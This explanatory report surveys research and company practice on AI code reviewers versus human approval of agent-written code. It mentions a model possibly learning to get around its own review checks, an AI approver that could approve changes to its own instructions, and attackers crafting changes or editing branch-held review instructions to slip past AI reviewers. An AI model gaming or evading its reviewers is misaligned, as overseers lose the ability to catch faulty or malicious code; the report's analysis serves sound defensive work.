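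The rise from 16 to 54 per cent means that many more changes now get a review with some substance, which is an improvement if people had been skimming them, but it doesn't measure how many defects remain. The under 1 per cent figure may understate how often the reviewer is wrong, because an engineer who thinks a finding is wrong can ignore it without marking it. In Anthropic's testing, 84 per cent of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines got findings, but only 31 per cent of those under 50 lines did.

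The third figure, from Clinton, is the closest to what an approver needs. It means that about two thirds of those bugs would still have got through. But the bugs were unusually difficult, since each had already passed whatever checks Anthropic had at the time, so catching a third of them is a considerable gain. Clinton doesn't explain how Anthropic arrived at the estimate. Anthropic's review agents can draw on a memory of past incidents, which would have given them an unfair advantage on those bugs if they had it during the test.

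### How AI reviewers compare with people

The most informative comparison so far is in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* by Yang, He and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. They built a benchmark called CRBugBench from 1,000 changes, each with a known bug, in the histories of 98 open-source projects. In half of the changes, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the merge and the author fixed it. In the other half, people discovered the bug only after the merge.

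The AI reviewer gets the repository as it stood at the time, the change and its description. Nobody tells it that there is a bug. It writes a list of findings, most serious first, and three language models decide by majority vote whether any of the top five describes the known bug.

| AI reviewer | Bugs people caught before the merge | Bugs people found after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
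| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |

Averaged over both halves, Opus 5 found 71.9 per cent of the bugs. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7 per cent.

Yang and colleagues also report that humans alone caught 50 per cent, and that humans and the best agent together would catch 82.1 per cent. The researchers set the human figure by taking half of the bugs from those that reviewers had caught and half from those they had missed, so it doesn't measure how good people are at review.

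The two columns of the table are more useful. If these rates held at the shop and Ben reviewed alongside Opus 5, the agent would catch nearly two thirds of the bugs he missed. If the agent replaced him, the shop would miss about a fifth of the bugs he would have caught. At these rates, the agent alone would find more bugs than Ben unless he caught more than about 76 per cent of them, which would be impressive.

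That is a strong result for AI review and gives some support to *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents now supersede human inspection. The paper points out that an agent can consider the full file, the tests and the history together, and applies the same scrutiny at any hour. But CRBugBench doesn't cover several things an approver needs.

The benchmark can't measure how often an agent would object to a sound change, because every change in it has a bug. Opus 5 listed about six findings per review. If the shop blocked every change with a finding, it might block most of its sound changes. If it blocked only changes with findings that the agent called serious, it would miss some of the bugs counted as found in the table.

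Performance also fell by up to 25.5 per cent on private code, which the researchers tested with 800 more tasks from two very large repositories at one company. In the open-source tasks, 46.1 per cent of bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 22.8 per cent in the private tasks, where finding the rest required knowledge of other files, of the project or of how the code behaves when it runs. That difference explains about a fifth of the drop. A company can't assume that an AI reviewer will do as well on its own code as on public code.

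The agents were better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems, while human reviewers were better at catching code that works but will be hard to maintain. The agents did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of files.

The agent opened the file containing the bug in 95.6 per cent of runs, so most of the failures came from misunderstanding the code. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both presented it as correct. Ben could make the same mistake. But if Ana's agent writes the code, the comment and the description, one misunderstanding can appear in all three and make them seem to confirm each other.

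Other tests from 2026 give much lower scores. In March, Kumar (2026) found in *SWE-PRBench* that eight models given only the diff detected 15 to 31 per cent of the issues human reviewers had raised, and that all eight did worse with more context. That test used older models and counted many kinds of issues as well as bugs. The two research systems in *CR-Bench-v2* couldn't run code or use tools. A score from one of these tests therefore describes a particular model with particular tools and can be out of date within months.

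### What happens when the reviewer has to say yes or no

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested approval itself. They asked three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models to accept or reject 90 agent-written fixes for Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 fixes passed the project's ordinary tests, but after stricter tests and a check by hand, the researchers classed 55 of them as wrong. These are the mistakes for which a reviewer is most needed, since the ordinary tests don't catch them. (The researchers' company, Trust My Bot, makes a product that uses AI review as a gate.)

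The best setting was Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, at which the model does more work before it answers. It rejected only 2 of the 35 correct fixes, but it accepted 25 of the 55 wrong ones, or 45 per cent. At low effort, it accepted 37 of the wrong fixes.

The true miss rate may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, another AI model judged that the stricter test checked for behaviour not requested in the bug report. Opus may have been right to accept some of those fixes.

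An approver with this miss rate still improves the code that gets merged. Shen and colleagues calculate that if one in six incoming fixes is wrong, about one in eleven of the fixes Opus approves at medium effort will be wrong. But a team with no other reviewer would still merge a lot of mistakes.

The models sometimes skipped their reasoning step, mostly at low effort, and every review without that step ended in acceptance. This is another reason for the shop to set the review level centrally, as with Copilot's Lite and Balanced reviews.

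The researchers also had Opus repeat 20 of its high-effort reviews, and it gave the same verdict every time. With only 20 repeats, the real rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16 per cent. Still, the result suggests that Ana wouldn't often get a refusal overturned just by asking again, and that a second review by the same model may add little.

### How shared mistakes weaken a second check

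Suppose Ana's coding agent checks its own work and misses 20 per cent of defects, and a separate AI reviewer also misses 20 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, the reviewer misses a fifth of the defects the agent missed, so 4 per cent of all defects (0.2 × 0.2) get past both.

If their errors are correlated, more will get through. The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two always miss the same defects. When both miss 20 per cent, the share that both miss is:

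0.2 × 0.2 + correlation × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + correlation × 0.16

If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of defects and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 12 per cent of defects (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16), three times as many as if their misses were unrelated.

| Correlation | Defects that both miss | Share of the agent's missed defects that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
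| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | None |

A less accurate reviewer can therefore be the better choice. If a reviewer missed 40 per cent of defects but its mistakes were unrelated to the agent's, it would leave 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the more accurate reviewer with a correlation of 0.5.

Some correlation is unavoidable, because some bugs are hard for everyone. Ben and Ana would both struggle with a fault that appears only when two customers log in at the same instant. So a high correlation between two AI systems doesn't prove that they share a flaw from their training.

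### Do AI reviewers miss the same bugs?

AI reviewers from different companies miss many of the same bugs, at least in security. For *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built SecPRBench, a collection of 265 changes that had accidentally introduced or left open a security flaw in software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Each flaw had got into the real project, so the project's own review had failed to stop it. An AI reviewer got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw.

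The eight models tested found between 32.5 and 78.1 per cent of the flaws. The three that together found the most were Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3, which come from different companies. Each missed between 58 and 67 flaws, and all three missed the same 27. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the expected overlap would have been only three or four flaws. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws, compared with an expected overlap of fewer than one if their mistakes had been unrelated.

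The researchers can't tell whether this is because the models learned from similar data, because those 23 flaws are very hard, or because the grading was too strict. It makes little difference to the shop, since the flaw goes undetected in each case. Together, the three models found 89.8 per cent of the flaws, which is well above the best single score but below what their separate scores would suggest.

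Evidence from outside code review is similar. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, summarises a study by Kim and colleagues, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, that compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more highly correlated errors. As models improve, then, a second one may have fewer mistakes to catch and be less likely to catch those that remain. A review isn't a multiple-choice question, though, so the 60 per cent figure can't be used directly in the calculation above.

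### Does a model go easy on its own code?

Language models tend to favour their own text when grading, a tendency researchers call self-preference. If this applied to code review, a model might approve a bug in its own code that it would have caught in someone else's.

GitHub's public records don't show that pattern. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that three of the four AI products they compared left 58 to 65 per cent more comments on average when reviewing pull requests written by the same product, which one wouldn't expect if they were approving those pull requests without scrutiny. But most of the difference came from a small number of pull requests with many comments, and the pull requests may have differed in size and difficulty. The researchers didn't know which changes had defects, so they couldn't test whether author and reviewer missed the same ones.

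OpenAI's study is more worrying because the same model wrote and reviewed the code. The reviewer found more of the known issues in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its performance on Codex's code dropped faster as it got less computing. Shared blind spots would explain this result, but Codex's mistakes might simply be harder for anyone to find. OpenAI watches for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks, and reported in December 2025 that the reviewer was still about as effective on Codex's pull requests as on people's.

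In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each write solutions to 116 programming problems, then review their own solutions and the other model's. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to submit a final version, either unchanged or corrected.

| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty solutions fixed | Working solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
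| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |

GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two thirds of its own faulty solutions, so reviewing one's own work can be quite useful. Claude fixed somewhat more of them, but it was also the stronger programmer. Working alone, Claude solved 91.4 per cent of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 71.6 per cent. GPT-5.5 did no better than Claude at fixing Claude's ten failures, and it broke 13 working solutions, many more than Claude did. An approver doesn't rewrite code, so it can't break solutions this way, but it could reject those that work.

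### Would another vendor's model help?

Adding an AI reviewer made by another company usually catches some extra bugs, but the reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as which company made it.

Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7 per cent. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the remaining difference could be chance, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing vendors. A cheaper model from Google did no better than the Claude model.

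The study is small and has one author, Song, who couldn't verify some of the records of Claude's reviews. Only a third of the material was code. Claude's reviews of its own model's work scored highest on the code, partly because they raised fewer false alarms.

CRBugBench gives even less support for mixing vendors. The researchers compared three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol with one review each by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In both cases, an agent combined the three reviews into one list.

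| Reviews combined | Bugs people caught before the merge | Bugs people found after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| One by GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Three by GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.0% | 53.6% |
| One each by three models | 66.8% | 52.8% |

The mixed team did no better than three copies of one model, and either arrangement cost more than three times as much as a single review. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list of findings raised its scores to 71.3 and 54.0 per cent at about the same cost. These scores count only the top five findings on the combined list, so they may leave out a bug that one reviewer found but the combining agent ranked too low. The three models in SecPRBench did much better together because the researchers counted everything any of them found.

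This suggests choosing the most capable reviewer the shop can afford and asking it for thorough reviews. The shop can add a strong model from another company for important code, and have a person look at whatever either model finds. If an agent merges the findings into one short list before the person sees them, the shop may lose much of the benefit.

### Do narrow review agents have separate blind spots?

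Anthropic has several agents review each pull request, each with a narrow focus. Clinton says this works better than a single all-purpose reviewer, partly because the agents "do not share biases and blindspots", but gives no data.

Agents with narrow review tasks plausibly miss fewer of the same mistakes. An agent that checks only access permissions won't be distracted by a badly named variable. But agents that run on the same model have the same gaps in knowledge. If the model is wrong about how a library handles expired sessions, narrowing the task won't correct the error.

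SecPRBench offers some evidence for each side. In 68 per cent of misses, the AI reviewer had reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but had explained it wrongly, so a narrower focus alone may not have helped. However, Opus 5.5 found 81.5 per cent of the flaws when it worked inside Anthropic's security review system, up from 73.8 per cent on the same tasks without it. The system also found six of the flaws that all eight models had missed. The same model can therefore find some flaws it would otherwise miss if it works differently. These reviews cost about ten times as much, though, and the reports that contained those six flaws each listed at least 14 findings, so somebody would have had to pick out the right one.

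Specialisation can also make an AI reviewer worse. When OpenAI's Codex Security was compared with an ordinary review using the same model, the share of flaws it found was 8.3 percentage points lower, mostly because it often reported nothing.

CRBugBench comes closest to testing Anthropic's arrangement. In one version, a lead agent split the review into lines of inquiry and gave them to other agents. Compared with a single agent, this setup found 6.0 percentage points more of the bugs that people had missed, but 3.7 points fewer of the bugs that people had caught.

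Giving each agent a separate conversation doesn't seem to make its judgement independent either. In Song's experiment, Claude did about equally well whether it reviewed the work in the conversation that produced it or in a new one, and it found largely the same errors. Clinton's claim is therefore too strong. Narrow agents can add coverage, but a company shouldn't multiply their miss rates as if their mistakes were unrelated.

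### Deliberately harmful changes

All of these figures are for honest mistakes. They probably overstate how well an AI reviewer would do against an insider or an attacker with Ana's account, because either could design a change that the reviewer is likely to miss. A reviewer that catches 80 per cent of accidental bugs might catch very few of these changes.

Ben has blind spots too, but an attacker can't study them as easily. Anyone can buy access to a commercial AI reviewer and learn how it behaves. If thousands of companies use the same one, a weakness in it affects all of them.

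Researchers have only begun to measure whether an AI reviewer catches what a second person would. Yang and colleagues describe several 2026 studies of security review, some of which found that the way an author describes a change can bias an AI reviewer's judgement of it. Copilot has a separate weakness, because it reads its review instructions from the proposed branch, where the author can edit them. Shen and colleagues cite a test in which an AI judge averaged only 55.4 per cent accuracy at identifying deliberately unsafe security fixes.

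Another of those studies, MalPR-Bench, found that AI reviewers often block a malicious pull request without identifying what is wrong with it. This stops the merge at first, but if the stated reason is wrong, Ana's colleagues may check it, find nothing and override the block as a false alarm.

Anthropic's security team tests new AI reviewers by trying to get malicious changes past them. Clinton doesn't report how often the reviewers catch these changes. A company that wants to count an AI approval as protection against insiders needs to measure how many malicious test changes its own reviewer would have approved.

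## What does a person's approval add when an agent wrote the code?

If AI reviewers share blind spots with the agents whose code they check, requiring Ben's approval as well can help catch mistakes, but only if he reads the change. In open-source projects, many agent-written changes show no sign that anyone read them, and reviewers at a large software company say they read less thoroughly than they would like. Even when an AI reviewer would find more bugs than Ben, he may still have something to add, but most of that also depends on his paying attention.

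### Do people review what agents write?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars, and found no recorded review on 61.4 per cent of them. It then compared agents with people in repositories that had pull requests from both.

| Who wrote the pull request | Pull requests with a recorded review | Reviewed only by AI | Reviewed by AI and people | Reviewed only by people |
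|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent | 6,835 of 9,616 | 57.63% | 34.29% | 8.08% |
| A person | 3,650 of 5,574 | 52.93% | 21.86% | 25.21% |

The last three columns are shares of the reviewed pull requests. If the unreviewed ones are included, a person visibly took part in about 30 per cent of cases, whether an agent or a person had written the code. So people in these projects neglected agents' work no more than each other's. But they rarely reviewed agents' work without an AI reviewer alongside, and their comments on it differed from those they wrote on each other's.

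About 26 per cent of the human comments on agents' pull requests only told an agent to do something, such as fix a failing test, compared with 1.6 per cent on people's pull requests. These figures may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers sorted comments by their wording. If Ben writes "@copilot fix the timeout", his comment counts as an instruction to an agent, but if he asks Ana to fix the timeout, it counts as review, even though he may have read the code equally closely in both cases. Conversely, the review category includes "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me), which people can write without reading the code.

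Duma and colleagues point out that a maintainer may study a change and approve it silently, leaving no trace of the reading. Their method would count that change as unreviewed.

The agents' pull requests come from AIDev, a public dataset whose reviews run from January to July 2025, and practice seems to have changed since. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tracked merged pull requests over a longer period in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. In mid-2025, more than half of those written by agents had no human review. By early 2026, the share without human review had fallen to nearly 14 per cent, about the same as for pull requests written by people.

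Much of that review may not have been independent. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1 per cent of agent-written pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5 per cent. If that developer counts as the author, as they should under a two-person rule, agents' code gets less independent review than people's code, though it gets more if the developer counts as a reviewer.

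In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that conversations in which a person reviewed an agent's code had 11.8 per cent more comments than those about human-written code. They analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Some of the discussion of agents' code was wasted effort. In one 16-comment exchange, an agent offered to move part of its change into a separate pull request, then wrote that it couldn't create one.

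Only 6,519 of the conversations, or 2.3 per cent, involved a person reviewing an agent's code. The study includes only changes that somebody commented on, so it can't measure how often people approve code without reading it.

### Are reviewers becoming less careful?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) report that people become more likely to approve agent-written pull requests as they review more of them. Among 400 people in the AIDev data who had each reviewed at least ten, the share of reviews that were approvals rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second half. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

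Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). Over roughly the same months, approvals of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

Better agents could also explain these numbers, because better code gets more approvals and needs fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and say they can't rule this out. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is evidence against a general improvement in agents. But reviewers gain experience as the months pass, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate.

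Agarwal and colleagues describe their trend as the opposite of this one. Both could be real, since more of the agents' changes may now get some human review while each review gets shallower.

For the most recent evidence, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft. A few hundred respondents answered each question about what had changed since AI-assisted coding arrived.

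| What reviewers experienced | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| They reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to | 47% | 19% |
| They felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| The description lacked context they needed | 20% | 47% |

As the last row shows, AI has helped in one respect, probably because agents write a description for every change. But 35 per cent of respondents said they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to at least half the time. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs".

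Developers who used AI to help with reviews reported slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because the busiest reviewers are the most likely to use it. These results are self-reported, and only 9 per cent of those invited took part.

Reviewers also say they are stricter with AI-written code, which seems inconsistent with rising approvals. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Of these, 52.3 per cent said they would probably accept a person's change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests and was described as only reorganising code without altering what it does. Only 19.7 per cent said the same of an AI's change. The real gap may be smaller, because the survey always asked about the person's version first and specified a *human* explanation only in the question about the AI's version.

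According to the survey, reviewers have extra work when authors submit generated code without a rationale, proper testing or a clear owner. Somebody has to supply what is missing before the change is safe to merge. In addition, 77.8 per cent of respondents said they had more pull requests to review than before.

Agarwal and colleagues offer a possible explanation for these conflicts. They used language models to sort the claims in 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, then built a map of causes and effects from those claims by hand. In practitioners' accounts, a heavy load leads to shallower reading and polished code makes reviewers less wary, while suspicion of AI makes people read more closely. The strongest effect may vary between teams, so a team that reports better reviews and one that reports rubber-stamping could both be right. The map records what practitioners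 believe, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

### Do an AI's comments make people better reviewers?

If Ben is short of time, he might start from an AI reviewer's comments. In the best controlled experiment on this, AI comments changed where reviewers looked but didn't help them find more of the planted problems.

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers do 72 reviews of short programs containing planted problems. Some reviewers had no review to start from, and some started from one written by ChatGPT using GPT-4. Others got a complete list of the planted problems and were told that an AI had produced it.

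| What the reviewer started from | Planted problems in the final review | Different lines commented on, all reviews together | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% (median) | 484 | 42 minutes |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% (median) | 371 | 56 minutes |
| A complete list | Usually 100% | 407 | 57 minutes |

ChatGPT's review barely changed the odds of finding a planted problem. But the experiment was small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about twice the odds. The differences in time could be due to chance.

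ChatGPT's reviews already identified 42 per cent of the planted problems on average, so the people who started from them reported few others. They kept 89 per cent of ChatGPT's points and mostly commented on the places it had flagged. People who started without a ChatGPT review looked in more varied places.

Ben's judgement is less independent if he begins with the AI reviewer's list, because he is likely to overlook what it overlooked. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the code themselves first and use the AI's comments as a further check. Developers may not like that order. In a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, described in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers generally preferred to see the AI's review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

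The GPT-4 experiment is old by AI standards, and there seems to be no comparable one with a 2026 model. A current model would flag more of the problems. Judging by the reviewers who got the complete list, people would mostly accept what it flagged. The final reviews would therefore improve, but the improvement would come from the model.

Telling Ben that an agent wrote the code may make him look at it longer. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. Participants spent up to 60 per cent longer on a passage when it had the label. But their eyes didn't move across it in smaller steps, which the researchers take to mean that they weren't reading more thoroughly.

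The researchers didn't measure whether participants found more faults. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) cites an earlier eye-tracking study that found AI-generated code received less visual attention. Participants in such experiments also know they are being watched and don't have a queue of other changes waiting, so they may read more carefully than a reviewer does on a Friday afternoon.

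AI assistance can also give a reviewer more to check. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024, in which an AI responded to reviewers' comments by writing fixes for the code's author to consider. Reviewers who could see these fixes felt responsible for checking them too. Total review time rose by 3.0 per cent, which could be chance, but Meta's team then hid the fixes from reviewers unless they chose to open them.

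### What a person can add besides finding bugs

Ben may know things that aren't in the repository, so his review of Ana's change could be useful even if an AI reviewer would catch more of the bugs. He might remember that the shop promised a business customer 15-minute sessions, or that another team is about to replace the login system, and either fact could make the change wrong even if the agent's code is flawless.

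Review comments reflect this difference. Zhong and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements to the code or pointed out defects. Human reviewers also asked what a change was for and told authors about the project's conventions. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT suggested only 10 per cent of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested for the same changes, but about 40 per cent of the issues that only ChatGPT raised were worthwhile.

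The purpose of a change is harder to establish when an agent wrote it. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) describes review as reconstructing a colleague's intent and weighing it against the needs of the project, which is difficult if no colleague formed an intent about the details. In Zhong and colleagues' data, questions meant to clarify a change made up 31 per cent of human reviewers' comments on people's code and 17 per cent of their comments on agents' code, possibly because reviewers had stopped expecting a useful answer.

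At the company Newman and colleagues studied, 71 per cent of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards matters such as design and intent, and 56 per cent said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. This shift seems sensible if something else reliably catches the bugs, but otherwise respondents may just be skimming the code and describing that favourably.

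Human reviewers can also lose their advantage in knowing what the code is meant to do. Once someone writes down the promise about 15-minute sessions, an AI reviewer can check for it. People also miss the wider effects of a change. One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the original problem but would have spoiled the way nearly everyone viewed their email. The team noticed this only after merging the fix.

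Ben also has the authority to refuse. He can tell Ana that the shop shouldn't lengthen its login sessions at all, and she then has to persuade him or take the matter to their manager. An AI reviewer can block a merge if an administrator has set it up that way, but its objections are easier to ignore. Zhong and colleagues found that at least 85 per cent of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended with its first comment. Developers adopted 16.6 per cent of the code that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5 per cent of the code that people suggested, though people's suggestions may also have been better.

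Ben's authority to refuse a change is worth little if he is penalized for using it. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees said of impatient authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another mentioned needing to merge three pull requests a week. If the shop judges Ana by how much she merges and Ben by how quickly he responds, he will probably refuse less often than he should.

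### The argument from answerability

Unlike an AI reviewer, Ben has to answer for his approval. His manager can stop him from approving login changes if he can't explain what he checked. A customer who sues would normally sue the shop rather than Ben, but a court can order him to testify, and his account of the review could help the court decide whether the shop took reasonable care.

Some organisations have guidelines that call for a person to review every pull request, both for security and because a human needs to be responsible. Newman and colleagues cite two examples, from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, and Debian, a version of Linux.

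However, accountability may not require a second person. Many of the reviewers in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* wanted the author to be accountable. Before starting on an AI-written change, 41.8 per cent looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code. One wrote, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output". If Ana already answers for her agent's code, Ben's approval adds someone who is accountable for judging it and had no stake in getting it merged.

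A company could instead make one manager answerable for everything its AI reviewer approves. The manager could explain why the company trusted the AI reviewer with login code, but probably not why a particular change had looked safe. The general explanation may be enough if the change was harmless, but after a serious incident, an employer or a court is likely to also want to know why that change had looked safe.

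The most serious objection is that a person who skims supplies only a signature. If Ben skims the code, he forms no judgement of it that he could explain six months later. Meanwhile, his colleagues assume that somebody checked it. He may also take the blame for a fault he had no realistic chance of finding in the time he had. One interviewee complained of "more responsibility on the people who are reviewing and zero responsibility on the authors".

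This is right about catching mistakes, and a skimmed approval is also poor protection against attackers, since someone with Ana's password can get one by asking. The approval's remaining value is that it gives Ben an incentive to read the next change properly, in case someone questions him later. That incentive fades if nobody ever questions him, or if he has too many changes to read them all properly.

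### Getting the person to read

A company can respond by making changes smaller. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 47 per cent of reviewers said they met changes that were too large at least half the time, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* found that 51 per cent put off or skip very large AI-written changes that the author hasn't divided into sensible parts. But only 18 per cent of Newman and colleagues' respondents had used or seen a rule that blocks changes over a certain size.

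Dividing a change also has drawbacks. If an agent splits one large change into ten, Ben has ten approvals to give, and he may never see how the parts fit together. If Yu and colleagues are right about habit, more routine approvals could even make him less careful. Each part should therefore make sense by itself, and Ben should have a description of the whole change to read before he reviews the parts.

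The reviewer should also be someone who didn't request the work, since a requester tends to share the agent's misunderstanding of the task. But that reviewer will start out knowing less about the change. Ana can help by reading the agent's code before she asks Ben to review it and by explaining what she wanted. Newman and colleagues' respondents rated these two measures the most helpful of 14 changes to their organisation or way of working. More than a quarter put each of them among their top two, although nobody measured whether either one improved reviews. Some of Khojah and colleagues' participants used the prompt printed above the AI-labelled code as a guide, so Ana could start by attaching her prompt to the pull request, which takes little effort.

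Neither measure shows whether Ben reads the code. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, showing them how their approval rates change alongside later defects, and having someone else check the work of anyone with a long run of approvals. The last would catch some careless reviewers, but good code also produces long runs of approvals.

Planting known defects would be a more direct test. The shop could occasionally send Ben an agent-written change with a deliberate defect, and make sure it couldn't be merged. A reviewer who catches half of such defects would miss five in a row only about 3 per cent of the time, so someone who misses all five probably isn't reading closely. If everyone on the team misses them, the more likely cause is that reviewers have too many changes to review and too little time.

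Reviewers should know that the shop runs these tests, or the first one will feel like a trap. No company seems to have published results from testing its human reviewers of agents' code this way. The shop could also give the same changes to its AI reviewer to see how Ben and the AI compare on its own code.

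## What have companies found after letting AI approve some changes?

Some companies let an AI reviewer give the only approval on changes they class as low risk, and send the rest to people. Companies that have published results report much faster merging and very few reverts, meaning merged changes that someone later undoes. Most of these figures can't show that AI approval is as safe as human approval, because the AI approves the changes that were already least likely to go wrong.

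### How Intercom's approver works

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reported in April 2026 that agents drove over 93 per cent of the pull requests in the company's two main codebases. Over 19 per cent of all pull requests had an AI approval and no human reviewer. A month later, the company explained more of the system in Fin's *Webinar Q&A*. (Fin is Intercom's customer-service agent, and the company also publishes under that name.)

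Intercom calls its approver Shrek. A pull request goes through it like this:

1. GitHub notifies Shrek, which starts up in a temporary, isolated environment where it can read the code and the proposed change.
2. Several agents examine the change in parallel. One judges whether the description states the problem well, and another whether the code does what the description says. Others look for safety concerns, faulty logic and departures from Intercom's own practices.
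3. Shrek approves if the verdict is positive, the change is small and low risk, and the repository's safety criteria allow AI approval for that area of the code.
4. Otherwise the change goes to a person, and software alerts the right team. Shrek asks authors to break up changes that are too large. Any engineer can also ask for a human review.
5. Intercom labels the pull request and logs the review comments, the decision, the test results and the merge.

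The engineer who ships the change must watch it go live, on average 12 minutes after the merge, and be ready to roll it back. Intercom hasn't published its size limit. Someone at the webinar asked about a 150-line limit, and the answer neither confirmed nor corrected the number.

In a test on old pull requests, Shrek objected to a one-line change to on-screen text. Intercom's engineers assumed this was a mistake until they saw that the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code, a contradiction Ben would probably have missed.

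Anyone at Intercom can edit Shrek's instructions if a peer approves the edit. That peer needs to be a person, or Shrek could approve changes to its own instructions. Whenever Intercom changes the agent or its prompts, it reruns Shrek on past pull requests with known problems, and it has found that even a newer model in the same family can give worse results.

Intercom says that before expanding the system, it worked with its auditor, Schellman, to confirm that the process and its records met SOC 2 and several other frameworks. The post includes no statement from Schellman.

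### What Intercom's revert rates compare

Intercom reports that it reverted 0.53 per cent of AI-written backend changes and 5.39 per cent of human-written ones. For the frontend, the part of the product that customers see, the rates were 0.22 and 2.00 per cent. Intercom treats these figures as evidence for its AI approver, but they group changes by author rather than by approver.

People probably approved most of the AI-written code. If agents drove 93 per cent of pull requests and AI alone approved 19 per cent, people must have approved at least 74 per cent, or about four in five of the agents' changes. The low revert rate may therefore be due more to Intercom's human reviewers than to Shrek.

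Intercom tested AI approval directly in a pilot of just over 100 pull requests and reverted none of them. The pilot was too small to establish the revert rate. If the true rate were 0.53 per cent, a pilot of 100 would still have no reverts about 59 per cent of the time.

Downtime from faulty code changes also fell by 35 per cent while the number of deployments doubled. That figure covers the whole company, including the large majority of changes that people still approved. In *How Building with AI Can Double the Throughput of Your Engineering Team* (Scanlan, 2026), an Intercom engineer attributes much of the company's higher output to better coding models, which arrived during the same period. Better models could also have reduced downtime.

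Intercom points out that people had approved every product change that caused a past outage. But people used to approve all of Intercom's changes, so any change that caused an outage would have had a person's approval, however good the reviewers were.

### Why AI-approved changes look safer

Suppose the shop merges 1,000 changes, half of them easy and half hard. It reverts 1 per cent of easy changes and 6 per cent of hard ones, whoever approves them. The AI reviewer approves 400 of the easy changes, and people approve the other 600 changes.

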